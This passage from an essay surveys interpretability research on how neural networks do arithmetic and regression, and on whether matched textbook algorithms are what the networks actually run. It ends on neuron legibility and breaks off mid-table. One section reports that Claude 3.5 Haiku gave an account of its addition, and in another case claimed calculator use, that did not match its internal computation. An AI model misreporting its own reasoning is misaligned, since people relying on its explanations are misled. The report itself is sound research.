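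When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance in its scores and the clock formula about 75 percent. They described the pizza method as previously unknown but comprehensible, a combination with few clear examples. Other networks ran several imperfect versions of the pizza method in parallel or placed the numbers on lines and curves instead of circles.

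Zhong and colleagues had checked every possible input and confirmed that the neurons double the angle, but had not explained how. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) found that the neurons do this by numerical integration, which approximates the area under a curve by adding up many small pieces. Examined in more detail, the unfamiliar method therefore contained a familiar one.

### An approximate Chinese remainder theorem

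The pizza result suggested that small changes in a network's design could lead it to learn an unrelated algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proposed that both methods are instances of one scheme, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, a result more than 1,500 years old.

The theorem splits a calculation into smaller ones. Since 12 = 3 × 4, we can add 10 and 3 on a twelve-hour clock by using a three-hour clock and a four-hour clock. On the three-hour clock, 10 and 3 become 1 and 0, which add up to 1. On the four-hour clock, they become 2 and 3, which also add up to 1. The only number from 0 to 11 that is 1 on both small clocks is 1, so 10 and 3 add up to 1 on the twelve-hour clock.

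This exact method cannot work for 59 or 113, which are prime. In the approximate version, each neuron responds to a group of neighbouring answers on its circle. On an ordinary twelve-hour clock, one neuron might respond to 0, 1 and 2. On the circle with steps of five hours, 1 lies between 8 and 6, so another neuron might respond to those three numbers, and only 1 would be in both groups.

A network needs few circles for this. McCracken and colleagues proved that if it chooses m frequencies at random for a clock with n hours, the right answer beats every other by more than a fraction δ of its own score, with probability at least ρ, whenever

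m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ))/(ln(π/δ) − 1).

With δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, five frequencies are enough for a 59-hour clock and nine for a 5,900-hour clock. In trained networks of several designs, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the clock's size. Nearly all first-layer neurons followed a single wave in each input. On a 66-hour clock, whose size is not prime, networks tended to use the frequencies that correspond to exact remainders.

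McCracken and colleagues call their scheme an abstract algorithm, a template that different networks can fill in differently. They compare it to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a set of linked points, which remains the same method whether a program stores its list of points to visit in a queue or some other structure. But the template fits different networks partly because it does not specify how a network combines the two numbers, which is where the clock and the pizza differ.

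### Was there ever a clock?

In December 2025, some of the same researchers also addressed this detail in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They studied hundreds of trained networks, as well as the clock and pizza models that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both the clock and pizza networks, the inputs to the neurons in the layer after attention filled a flat disc, as midpoints do. If the clock network's attention layer had already added the angles, its inputs should have lain on a circle. The neurons in both networks also responded most strongly when the two numbers were close together, a pattern that had previously distinguished the pizza from the clock.

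Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the pure clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. They found a different pattern only in networks that received the two numbers side by side instead of combined. These networks kept both circles intact, and their neurons responded about equally strongly whatever the difference between the numbers.

*Grokking Can Be Steered* (November 2026) reports networks that pass a test for the clock method. The test measures how little a network's score for the right answer depends on the difference between the two inputs. The original clock network got 0.85 and the pizza network 0.17, while the new networks, trained on arithmetic modulo 31, got between 0.976 and 0.990. The study also shows that a good fit is not enough to tell the methods apart, because each method's formula explains 81 percent of the variance in artificial scores generated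 from the other's.

The two findings may be compatible, because one is about the network's outputs and the other is about its internal values. A network that keeps both circles intact can produce scores that hardly depend on the difference, even if it does not combine the numbers in the way the clock account describes. Another November 2026 work, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still describes the algorithm these networks learn as trigonometric identities. That remains a fair description of the waves they use, but the multiplication step is now in doubt for the original networks.

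### A bag of heuristics for ordinary sums

Language models learn arithmetic from text along with everything else. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four models with 6 billion to 70 billion parameters do arithmetic. Using activation patching, they found that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position of a prompt such as "226 − 68 =". Neurons in the middle and later layers then raise the scores of possible answers. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough to account for most of the models' arithmetic performance.

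Many of these neurons follow simple rules. One in Llama3-8B is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of those numbers. Suppose a hypothetical second neuron raises the scores of numbers from 140 to 160, and a hypothetical third raises those of numbers that end in 8. Then all three neurons raise the score of 158, and no more than two raise the score of any other number. Other rules concern even numbers, patterns of digits, or pairs of equal numbers. Nikankin and colleagues call the collection a bag of heuristics.

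A program assigned 91 percent of the important neurons to at least one type of rule. When the researchers switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 percent, on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems. The model still solved some of the problems where the rule applied because each answer depends on several rules and because many neurons miss some of the cases they should cover.

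Problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons than those it got right, so its mistakes did not come from a lack of rules. On average, though, the neurons gave the right answer slightly less support on the problems it got wrong. The rules also developed differently from the clock. In Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published saved versions from throughout its training, they accumulated gradually, and Nikankin and colleagues found no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier mechanism.

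Both the bag of heuristics and the approximate remainder theorem find an answer where several groups of numbers overlap. On the modular clock, one formula with a handful of frequencies generates all the groups. In the language models, each rule can be understood on its own, but describing them all requires listing thousands of neurons with their separate ranges and exceptions. Nikankin and colleagues also chose the categories themselves and counted a neuron as matching a rule when the overlap exceeded 60 percent, so a neuron's label describes it only roughly.

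### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found more order in similar models. They gave GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models represented each number by its position along a line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. On the circle that repeats every 10 numbers, 36 is in the same place as 6, 16 and 26. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this shape, the line and circles together, a generalised helix.

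To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers gave it a prompt with a wrong number and inserted activations for the right one. The original activations raised the score of the right answer by 8.34, and activations rebuilt from the helix alone raised it by 7.21. Activations rebuilt from a standard statistical summary with the same number of dimensions raised it by 6.13, and those rebuilt from a polynomial by 3.09. The helix did worse than the summary for integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so it is probably not the models' whole representation of numbers.

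In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the two helices to the last position. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the model runs a version of the clock algorithm, but they could not determine how the neurons combine two helices into one. They suspect that the neurons use trigonometric identities, but note that Nanda and colleagues had not managed to isolate that calculation either.

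The helix and the heuristics may partly describe the same neurons, since two of the models appear in both studies. We can describe a neuron that responds to every sum ending in 5 as following either a wave that repeats every ten numbers or a rule about last digits. A neuron that responds to a broad range of numbers looks like part of a slower wave. The studies still disagree over whether these neurons carry out one organised calculation or each separately add support for certain answers. The answer depends on the step that neither study has explained.

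### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In work published in 2025 on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, answers 36 + 59. One path approximates the sum, and another works out its last digit. If the first path narrows the answer to between 88 and 97, for example, and the second gives a last digit of 5, the answer must be 95.

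The second path works like a memorised table. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes a feature (a pattern of activity with a recognisable meaning) that responds when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. This resembles the rules of Nikankin and colleagues, but the tasks are more clearly divided. The tracing method keeps attention patterns fixed and cannot account for all of the model's activity, so Lindsey and colleagues present their circuits as partial descriptions.

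When asked how it got 95, the model gave the schoolbook method of adding the units, carrying the one and adding the tens. It had learned to write that explanation from text in which people explain their sums, and the explanation was not based on its own calculation. In another case, the model's explanation of how it found a cosine included using a calculator, though it had none. A familiar algorithm in a model's explanation is therefore not evidence that the model uses that algorithm.

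Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that one way these models differ from human thinkers is that they run several mechanisms in parallel. If so, a model may not use a single algorithm for addition.

### The same neurons for digits, words and code

The early studies of language models used bare sums. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, July 2026) tested whether the same neurons also handle word problems and Python code. It compared the most important neurons for each format in three Llama models. The overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, which suggests that the formats share a core set of neurons and also use more specialised ones.

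The researchers then looked at problems that Llama-3-8B solved in one format but not in another. For example, it solved 97 percent of multiplications written as code but only 65 percent of those written as word problems. They copied the shared neurons' activations from a successful run into a failed run with the same numbers. This corrected more than 97 percent of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80 to 85 percent in multiplication. Copying the same number of random neurons corrected almost none.

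This is strong evidence that the shared neurons carry the answer in every format, but weaker evidence that they reach it by the same steps, since a successful run with the same numbers already contains the right result. On average, only 30.6 percent of the shared neurons had exactly the same types of rule in all three formats, though this is a strict measure because a neuron can have several types. The average overlap between two formats was 75 percent. The bag-of-heuristics explanation therefore applies beyond bare sums, but the neurons' rules vary more with the format than their labels suggest.

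### Regression as gradient descent

Zhong and colleagues mention regression from examples in the prompt as another task on which networks had seemed to rediscover known algorithms. The model is given inputs x with their outputs y and has to predict the output for a new input. In 2022, Shivam Garg and colleagues showed that transformers trained on linear versions of this task predict about as well as least squares, the standard method.

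Johannes von Oswald and colleagues proposed in 2023 that the transformers do this by gradient descent, the same method used to train neural networks. Suppose the prompt contains the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the rule is y = wx with an unknown w. Gradient descent starts with w = 0. At each step it multiplies each example's error by its x, sums the results, and adds a small fraction of the total to w. With a fraction of 0.1, the first step gives w = 0.1 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 1, so the prediction for a new input of 3 is 3.

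An attention layer without the usual exponentiation and division can do the same calculation. It multiplies the new input by each example's input, which gives 3 and 6, and uses these products as weights for the examples' outputs. The result is 0.1 × (3 × 2 + 6 × 4) = 3, as before. Von Oswald and colleagues proved this equivalence. They also trained single layers of this kind, which very closely matched one step of gradient descent. For deeper networks, a modified version of gradient descent was a better match.

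Other known methods reach the same answer by different steps. Deqing Fu and colleagues argued in late 2023 that full transformers resemble an iterative form of Newton's method, which converges much faster. The table shows both methods on the example above, where the correct w is 2.

| Step | Gradient descent | Newton's method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 1.500 | 1.500 |
| 3 | 1.750 | 1.875 |
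| 4 | 1.875 | 1.992 |

Gradient descent and Newton's method reach the same answer given enough steps, so Fu and colleagues compared the predictions available at successive layers. The predictions improved at about the rate of Newton's method. In 2022, Ekin Akyürek and colleagues had already found that their shallower transformers resembled gradient descent, their deeper ones resembled least squares, and large models came close to the Bayes-optimal predictor.

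The differences were larger on unusual inputs. If we double every number in the example, least squares still finds w = 2. One step of gradient descent with the same fraction gives 0.1 × (2 × 4 + 4 × 8) = 4, twice the right value, because the fraction suited the old scale. Ruiqi Zhang, Spencer Frei and Peter Bartlett proved in 2023 that a trained layer of simplified attention is fragile in this way when the distribution of its inputs changes. Omar Naim, Guilhem Fouilhé and Nicholas Asher later trained ordinary transformers on functions of a single input and found that they failed outside the range of their training data. They took this as evidence that these models do not implement a general regression algorithm.

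The account is weaker still for language models trained on ordinary text. Gradient descent that uses all the examples at once gives the same result whatever their order, but Lingfeng Shen, Aayush Mishra and Daniel Khashabi pointed out in 2023 that language models' predictions often change when the order of the examples in the prompt changes.

### What became of the first explanations

| First explanation | Outcome by late 2026 |
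| --- | --- |
| Clock for modular addition | Generalised: the waves remain, but the multiplication step is in dispute |
| Pizza for modular addition | Generalised: its midpoints also appear in the supposed clock network |
| All frequencies for modular multiplication | Replaced by a clock for exponents |
| Bag of heuristics for ordinary sums | Kept, and extended to word problems and code |
| Clock on a helix for ordinary sums | Partly kept: interventions support the helix, but nobody has isolated the clock step |
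| Gradient descent for regression | Kept for a single simplified layer, and replaced or disputed for full transformers |

These explanations have lasted best in their descriptions of how networks represent their inputs, for example as circles, waves or ranges. Most revisions concerned how the networks combine those inputs, which is usually what distinguishes one algorithm from another.

Several of the revisions replaced one textbook idea with another. Discrete logarithms, numerical integration, the remainder theorem and Newton's method were all published long before anyone looked for them in a network. This supports the view that small networks trained on mathematical tasks often use methods people have already described. But researchers tend to look first for methods they know, and they still don't agree on how language models combine two numbers.

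## Whether a matching algorithm is the one the network runs

Researchers know of so many matches partly because they look for them in small models trained on tasks with textbook solutions, and are more likely to publish when the match is good. The list of successes might look much the same if networks seldom ran known algorithms. Even a good match doesn't show that the network runs that algorithm, because several different algorithms can pass the same tests on the same network.

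### How a low rate can look high

Suppose small networks can learn 1,000 tasks, and trained networks run a known algorithm on 200 of them. Researchers study 100 of the tasks. They prefer tasks with well-known solutions, so they find 60 matches, where a random choice would include about 20. They then publish nine-tenths of the matches and one-tenth of the failures, which makes 54 papers that report a match and 4 that don't. The success rate in the literature is therefore 93 percent, compared with 20 percent across all 1,000 tasks.

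In terms of odds,

published odds = true odds × effect of choosing tasks × effect of choosing results.

Here the odds are 1/4 × 6 × 9 = 13.5, or 54 to 4. Either effect alone would at least triple the rate, with the choice of tasks raising it to 60 percent and the choice of results raising it to 69 percent. I invented these numbers, and nobody knows the real ones. The choice of results may have a weaker effect than I have assumed for procedures that are new but comprehensible, since the pizza method for modular addition was published because it was new. It is much harder to write a paper about a network that nobody could make sense of.

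To measure the true rate, someone would have to fix a list of tasks in advance and report every outcome. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) came fairly close in *Opening the AI black box*. They listed 62 tasks on lists of bits or whole numbers, such as adding two binary numbers, and built a program that tries to turn a trained network into Python code automatically. Their networks were recurrent, meaning they read a list one item at a time and carry a state from each step to the next. In the network for binary addition, the states fall into four tight clusters, one for each combination of output bit and carry bit. The program tries every way of labelling such clusters and keeps the labels that give the shortest code.

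Michaud and colleagues' program produced code that solved the task perfectly in 32 of the 62 cases, or 52 percent. Several choices probably raised this figure. The researchers dropped any task that their networks failed to learn perfectly, favoured tasks whose known solutions suit this kind of network, and searched for the smallest network that worked. But their program could recognise only states that encode bits or whole numbers, so some of the other 30 networks may run simple procedures that it could not express. The figure also counts short programs whether or not anyone had described them before.

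There is a similar method for transformers, but no comparable rate. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026), Huang, Bakalova and colleagues translate small transformers into a variant of RASP, a programming language designed to describe what transformers compute. The first translation is enormous because its length grows exponentially with the number of layers. They then remove whatever doesn't affect the predictions and replace learned tables with simple operations where they can. They accept the result if it agrees with the network on at least 90 percent of inputs.

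The method often produced short, familiar programs, such as counting brackets or copying with an induction head, for models that also worked on inputs longer than those in training. It did not succeed for models that failed on longer inputs, which Huang and colleagues suspect rely on tangled mechanisms unlike programs. The failures may also be partly due to the method, which simplifies the network's normalisation steps in a way that tends to be accurate only for models that generalise. Either way, a researcher who studies only networks that generalise well will find more textbook programs than one who studies trained networks regardless of how well they generalise.

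Researchers also choose which models to study. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that nobody has said what a representative sample of language models would be, or what makes circuits in two models "the same". Circuits could count as the same because they do the same job, sit in the same layer, appear at the same point in training, connect to similar parts, or have similar weights.

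Trott tried some of these comparisons on heads that attend to the previous token, which supply the first half of an induction circuit, in 36 Pythia models (four sizes, with nine random starting points each). The heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens, in all four sizes. The training step alone explained 95 percent of the variation in how strongly the best head attended to the previous token. The layer in which the heads appeared varied much more. This is good evidence that a simple mechanism recurs across a family of models, but Trott picked these heads because they are so simple and useful that most models should have them.

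### 45,702 explanations of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests allow only one explanation of a given network. They trained a network to compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, making it small enough to search exhaustively.

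One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. The two methods always give the same output, but their intermediate values differ.

| Inputs | At least one | Not both | Only the first | Only the second | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
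| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Interpretability researchers usually search in one of two ways, and Méloux and colleagues tried both. The first is to find the circuit and then work out what it does. Méloux and colleagues deleted neurons and connections in every possible combination and kept the 85 remaining circuits that still computed XOR perfectly by themselves. They then looked for a logical operation that fitted each neuron's activity, and often found more than one. For example, a neuron that adds its two inputs has an activity of 0, 1, 1 or 2 in the four cases above. If we call it "on" above 0.5, it computes "at least one", and if we call it "on" above 1.5, it computes "both". The 85 circuits averaged 536 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

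The second way is to start with an algorithm, look for neurons that could hold its intermediate values, and test them by swapping activations. Méloux and colleagues counted 56 logical formulas for XOR that were simple enough for a network of this depth, but they tried only the two in the table. Both passed perfectly, in a total of 159 different placements.

So a researcher who tried only one of the two formulas, whichever it was, would have reported that the network implements it. Méloux and colleagues note that there is no systematic way to choose which algorithms to test, and that people propose a few by hand. I expect these to come mostly from textbooks. If so, non-uniqueness inflates the record of known algorithms, as the choice of tasks does, because researchers test the textbook algorithm first and may never test its rivals.

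Larger networks had more possible explanations. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first search. The circuit-first search found no network with exactly one interpretation, and the algorithm-first search found exactly one placement in fewer than 2 percent of networks. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the numbers, at least up to four operations, so a model that has to use its neurons for many tasks may have fewer rival explanations. But Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

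These totals exaggerate the disagreement about algorithms, because the same formula in two places counts as two explanations. XOR also has only four different inputs, apart from some random noise, so there are few inputs on which one explanation could fail and another succeed. Addition on a 113-hour clock has thousands of inputs, but the clock network was still disputed later, because removing the main frequencies would also have ruined a network running the pizza method.

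### Matching any algorithm with a complicated enough mapping

Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 raised a version of this problem, as Geiger and colleagues recount. They argued that loose definitions of computation are trivial, because with enough freedom we can pair the states of almost any physical system with the states of almost any program. David Chalmers replied in 1996 that, to run a program, a system's parts must also affect one another in the way the program's parts do. Swapping activations tests roughly that condition.

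Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this condition isn't enough if the mapping between the network and the algorithm can be as complicated as we like. Besides a network that is large enough and solves the task, their theorem requires different inputs always to produce different activations in every layer, and every layer to have some set of activations that leads to each possible output. (A last assumption, that the possible inputs can be listed, holds for any text.)

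The mapping can then act roughly like a lookup table. It identifies the input from the activations and returns the value that the algorithm would have computed by that stage. When a researcher replaces that value with another, the mapping finds the output that the algorithm would now give and supplies activations that produce it. The network therefore passes the swap test even though the algorithm is in the mapping rather than the network.

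Sutter and colleagues then showed that a computer can learn such mappings in practice. One of their tasks was the kind of name puzzle that GPT-2 small had solved, where "John gave a drink to" continues with "Mary". The proposed algorithm records whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other name. When they used a reversible neural network with eight layers as the mapping, a Pythia model with 410 million parameters matched the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training, although the model only began to solve the puzzle after about 3,000 steps. The match was already perfect before training, when the weights were random numbers and the model was not working out who received the drink.

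The theorem casts doubt on results that rely on training a flexible mapping to find an algorithm's variables and then treating a high score as proof. Some earlier results don't depend on such a mapping. For example, D'Angelo and colleagues could read the smoothing circuit's steps from its attention patterns.

### Restricting the mapping

An obvious reply is to allow only simple mappings, as most researchers already do. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear mappings came close to a perfect match only at the end of training, and their scores rose roughly in step with the model's own ability. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to count this in favour of linear mappings, but admit they cannot justify this view formally. Linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may be learning part of the task themselves.

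*Parasite Features*, by some of the same researchers, shows one way linear mappings can fail. Suppose a model stores the gender of a sentence's subject as a number g, which is −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman". The model predicts "are" if another number, s, is above 0.5 and "is" otherwise. Both subjects are singular, so s is 0 for both, and gender has no effect on the verb.

A researcher now describes the same activations with two new coordinates, a = s + g and b = s − g. For "the man", a is −1 and b is 1. For "the woman", a is 1. If we run the model on "the man" but insert the a from "the woman", both coordinates equal 1. Converting back gives s = (a + b)/2 = 1, and the model predicts "are". By the swap test, the model appears to use the subject's gender to choose between a singular and a plural verb, which no competent model of English does. This happens because a combines g, which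 differs between the two inputs but doesn't affect the verb, with s, which does affect it.

The researchers produced this effect in a real model, Pythia-1B. Nobody would mistake that feature for a real one, but they found a more plausible one in Llama-3.1-8B, for the carry in two-digit addition. In 27 + 64 = 91, turning the carry off should change the answer to 81. The researchers found a direction that did this by using a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of two dimensions, because a rotation alone was not flexible enough. When they removed those two dimensions from the model, its accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. The model can apparently add without them, although other parts may have compensated.

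They also found a warning sign when they mapped the plane formed by the two dimensions. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but the answer changed along the other. For real subject-verb agreement, by contrast, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. A researcher can check for this mismatch as well as the swap score.

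### Predictions on new inputs

Geiger and colleagues reply to the theorem differently. They accept that a network implements every algorithm that passes the test, however strange the mapping, but they argue that not every such claim explains something. They want an explanation to help predict how a network will behave on untried inputs or after further training. For example, if a child has learned to compare two pairs of shapes or faces by checking each pair first, we expect the child to be able to compare pairs of arrows too.

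The complicated mappings fail this test, at least for the name puzzle. A mapping that Sutter and colleagues trained on one set of names scored low on another set, though it had done well on new sentences with familiar names. Testing on held-out ordinary examples is therefore too weak a check. The new inputs have to differ in a way that would expose a codebook. Feder and Urbanke provide a good example with their scrambled labels, because they calculated the transformer's loss on the altered strings before measuring it.

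Some non-uniqueness is harmless because one description is just more detailed than the other. For example, a training run that uses Adam also uses gradient descent, since Adam is a version of gradient descent. Likewise, the clock and the pizza can both be instances of McCracken and colleagues' remainder scheme. Méloux and colleagues mention a harder case from physics, where Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics describe the world in different terms but predict the same motions. They think it may be similarly acceptable to have several explanations of a model if people mainly want to predict and control it.

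I think that is reasonable, but it makes "this network implements a known algorithm" a much weaker claim. If a network matches several algorithms equally well, we learn little about it from the fact that one of them is in a textbook. The known algorithm should have to correctly predict something that the others get wrong.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose a stricter standard, under which an explanation should concern the model itself, refer to things that really exist in it, trace causes and be falsifiable. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers should also account for the parts of the network that an explanation leaves out. In their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one. Two further checks follow from the results above and take little work. Researchers can run the same search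 on an untrained network and for a rival algorithm that gives the same outputs. If either search succeeds, the original match is weak evidence.

### The claim that we already know the mechanism

Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, think this search starts from a mistake. In their view, we already know the mechanism because people designed and built neural networks, and we also know what the networks are for and which mathematical function they are trained to approximate. They call it "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst" to describe such systems as black boxes, because an air of mystery helps to sell AI. They also don't accept unpredictable behaviour as a sign of mystery, since pendulums and databases can behave unpredictably too.

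Anyone with a network's weights can inspect every number, and sometimes a page of algebra is enough to explain what training computes, as with word2vec. But we can't tell from the design and the task alone which procedure training has produced. Gatmiry and colleagues' sorting transformers had the same design and task, yet the researchers had to experiment on them to find out why only some could sort longer lists.

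Méloux and colleagues' results might seem to support a subtler version of Guest and colleagues' view, in which the network's arithmetic is the only fact and the algorithms are just ways of talking about it. I find this view hard to refute for the XOR network, because if two explanations agree on every input and every possible intervention, choosing between them changes no prediction. The sorting transformers are different because the two procedures led to different mistakes.

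## Legibility in large models, 2025 to 2026

Researchers can't ask which algorithm a large language model runs until they have parts they can describe. For several years, most interpretability researchers thought neurons, the obvious candidates, were the wrong parts to use because many of them respond to seemingly unrelated things. The best-known example of these "polysemantic" neurons, in the image network InceptionV1, responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars.

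### Three concepts in two neurons

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons was superposition. On this account, a network with fewer neurons than concepts represents each concept as its own pattern of activity across many neurons, with as little overlap between patterns as possible. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity, since a neuron can be polysemantic for other reasons. For example, a network may have as many neurons as concepts but store the concepts along axes that are rotated relative to the neurons.

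In a small example of superposition, a network with two neurons, whose activity can be negative, could store three concepts as arrows 120 degrees apart.

| Concept | First neuron | Second neuron |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | 1 | 0 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Tree | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To check for a concept, a later part of the network multiplies each of the two neurons' activities by the matching number in that concept's row, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero. If only a cat is present, the totals are 1 for "cat" and −0.5 for each of the other two concepts, and the negative totals become zero. Three concepts therefore fit into two neurons without error if they appear one at a time. If a cat and a car appear together, both of their totals fall to 0.5. But if each concept independently appears in one percent of pictures, two or more appear together in only about 3 pictures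 out of 10,000, so the overlap seldom matters.

*Toy Models of Superposition*, published by Anthropic researchers on the Transformer Circuits Thread in 2022, traced how polysemantic neurons arise in small networks. If they arose the same way in large models, studying one neuron at a time would be nearly useless. The first neuron in the table takes part in all three concepts, and a different choice of arrows would have mixed the concepts differently and worked just as well.

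So researchers trained a second model to untangle the first. Anthropic's *Interpretability info sheet* calls this dictionary learning, and the usual tool is a sparse autoencoder. It converts a layer's activations x into a much longer list of numbers f₁, f₂ and so on, called features, and then tries to rebuild x from them:

x ≈ f₁ × d₁ + f₂ × d₂ + …

Training adjusts each feature's direction d to reduce the error, and penalises the autoencoder for using many features at once. Researchers hope that each feature will then represent one concept.

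Sparse autoencoders rebuild a model's activations only approximately. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that putting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time into a single layer usually made a language model predict as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary hosted at Stanford, notes that sparse autoencoders also did worse than simple baselines on AxBench, which tests methods for detecting concepts in a model and steering its output.

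### A satisfying account for about a quarter of prompts

Anthropic's 2025 attribution graphs also rely on a second model, a cross-layer transcoder, which approximates what the neurons compute instead of only reconstructing their activations. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. An attribution graph shows which features influenced which others in producing a particular output. The two paths for 36 + 59 came from such a graph.

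*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. The published examples come from that quarter. The researchers chose the prompts and judged for themselves which insights were satisfying, so the rate for ordinary use could be quite different. Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, reports that understanding the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort, while the reasoning of current models can run to thousands of words.

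For the other three-quarters, we can't tell whether the model's procedure was too complicated or the tool was too weak. The tracing method holds attention patterns fixed, for example, so a procedure that depends on where the heads attend would look incomplete even if it were simple.

### Counting characters along a curve

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed account of line breaking. A model continuing a text with fixed-width lines has to predict when the next line starts. If the lines are 60 characters wide and the current one has 55, there is room for a space and "tin" but not for a space and "aluminium". The model receives tokens rather than single characters, so it has to learn how long each token is and add up the lengths.

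Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the count as a position on a curve that winds through about six dimensions of its activations, where a programmer would use a counter. On a straight line of the same length, 41 and 42 would be hard to tell apart, while a separate direction for every count would require far more dimensions. The bends keep neighbouring counts close together and move the others apart, using few dimensions.

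The model represents the width of the previous lines on a similar curve. An attention head compares the current line's character count with this width by rotating one curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The head then attends strongly to the last line break when the current line is almost full. Several heads do this with different offsets, and their combined output gives the number of characters left in the line. The model represents this number and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions, so a single straight boundary separates words that fit from words that don't.

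Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues tested the account by changing the stored count and by altering the text. Inserting characters such as "@@", which mark a position in some computer files, drew the counting heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction.

In broad outline, the mechanism counts, subtracts and compares, as a programmer would. But no textbook describes counting by rotating one curve against another, so at that level of detail the mechanism, like the pizza method for modular addition, is legible without being a known algorithm. It also covers only one narrow skill, chosen partly because the right answer is easy to calculate, and explaining it took a long paper.

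### The cat, the car and "do it yourself"

Nick Cammarata worked with Chris Olah on InceptionV1 and helped find the evidence for superposition. He later joined Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools. On October 15, 2026, he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field, himself included, had misread that evidence, and that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

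The cat-and-car neuron turned out to respond to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review. Cammarata also re-examined a circuit that he and Olah found in 2019, in which a car detector seemed to spread its signal over a set of dog neurons. They had assumed that later neurons recovered the car signal from those dog neurons. Cammarata now reports that none do, and he knows of no other published circuit of that kind.

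Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had made sense, which Cammarata blames on flaws in the network's design, made worse by weak tools. When he retrained the network with later design improvements but the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as one for many kinds of car, and the larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars. Superposition predicts instead that a network short of neurons will pack unrelated concepts together.

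Cammarata argues that most of the remaining mixtures come from what he calls recursive generalization. As training goes on, a neuron starts detecting things related to what it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would call the neuron polysemantic, although each step is reasonable.

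This makes the mixture less arbitrary than superposition would, but not predictable. A neuron is legible only if people can predict what it does on new inputs, and few people who knew that a neuron detects "iy" would have guessed "do it yourself".

Cammarata's figures for language models are far higher than earlier ones.

| Source | Model | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Small one-layer transformer | The median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability |
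| OpenAI, 2023 | GPT-2 | About 1.7 percent of neurons were interpretable, by the most generous measure |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | About 90 percent had one main job, 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent were not yet understood |

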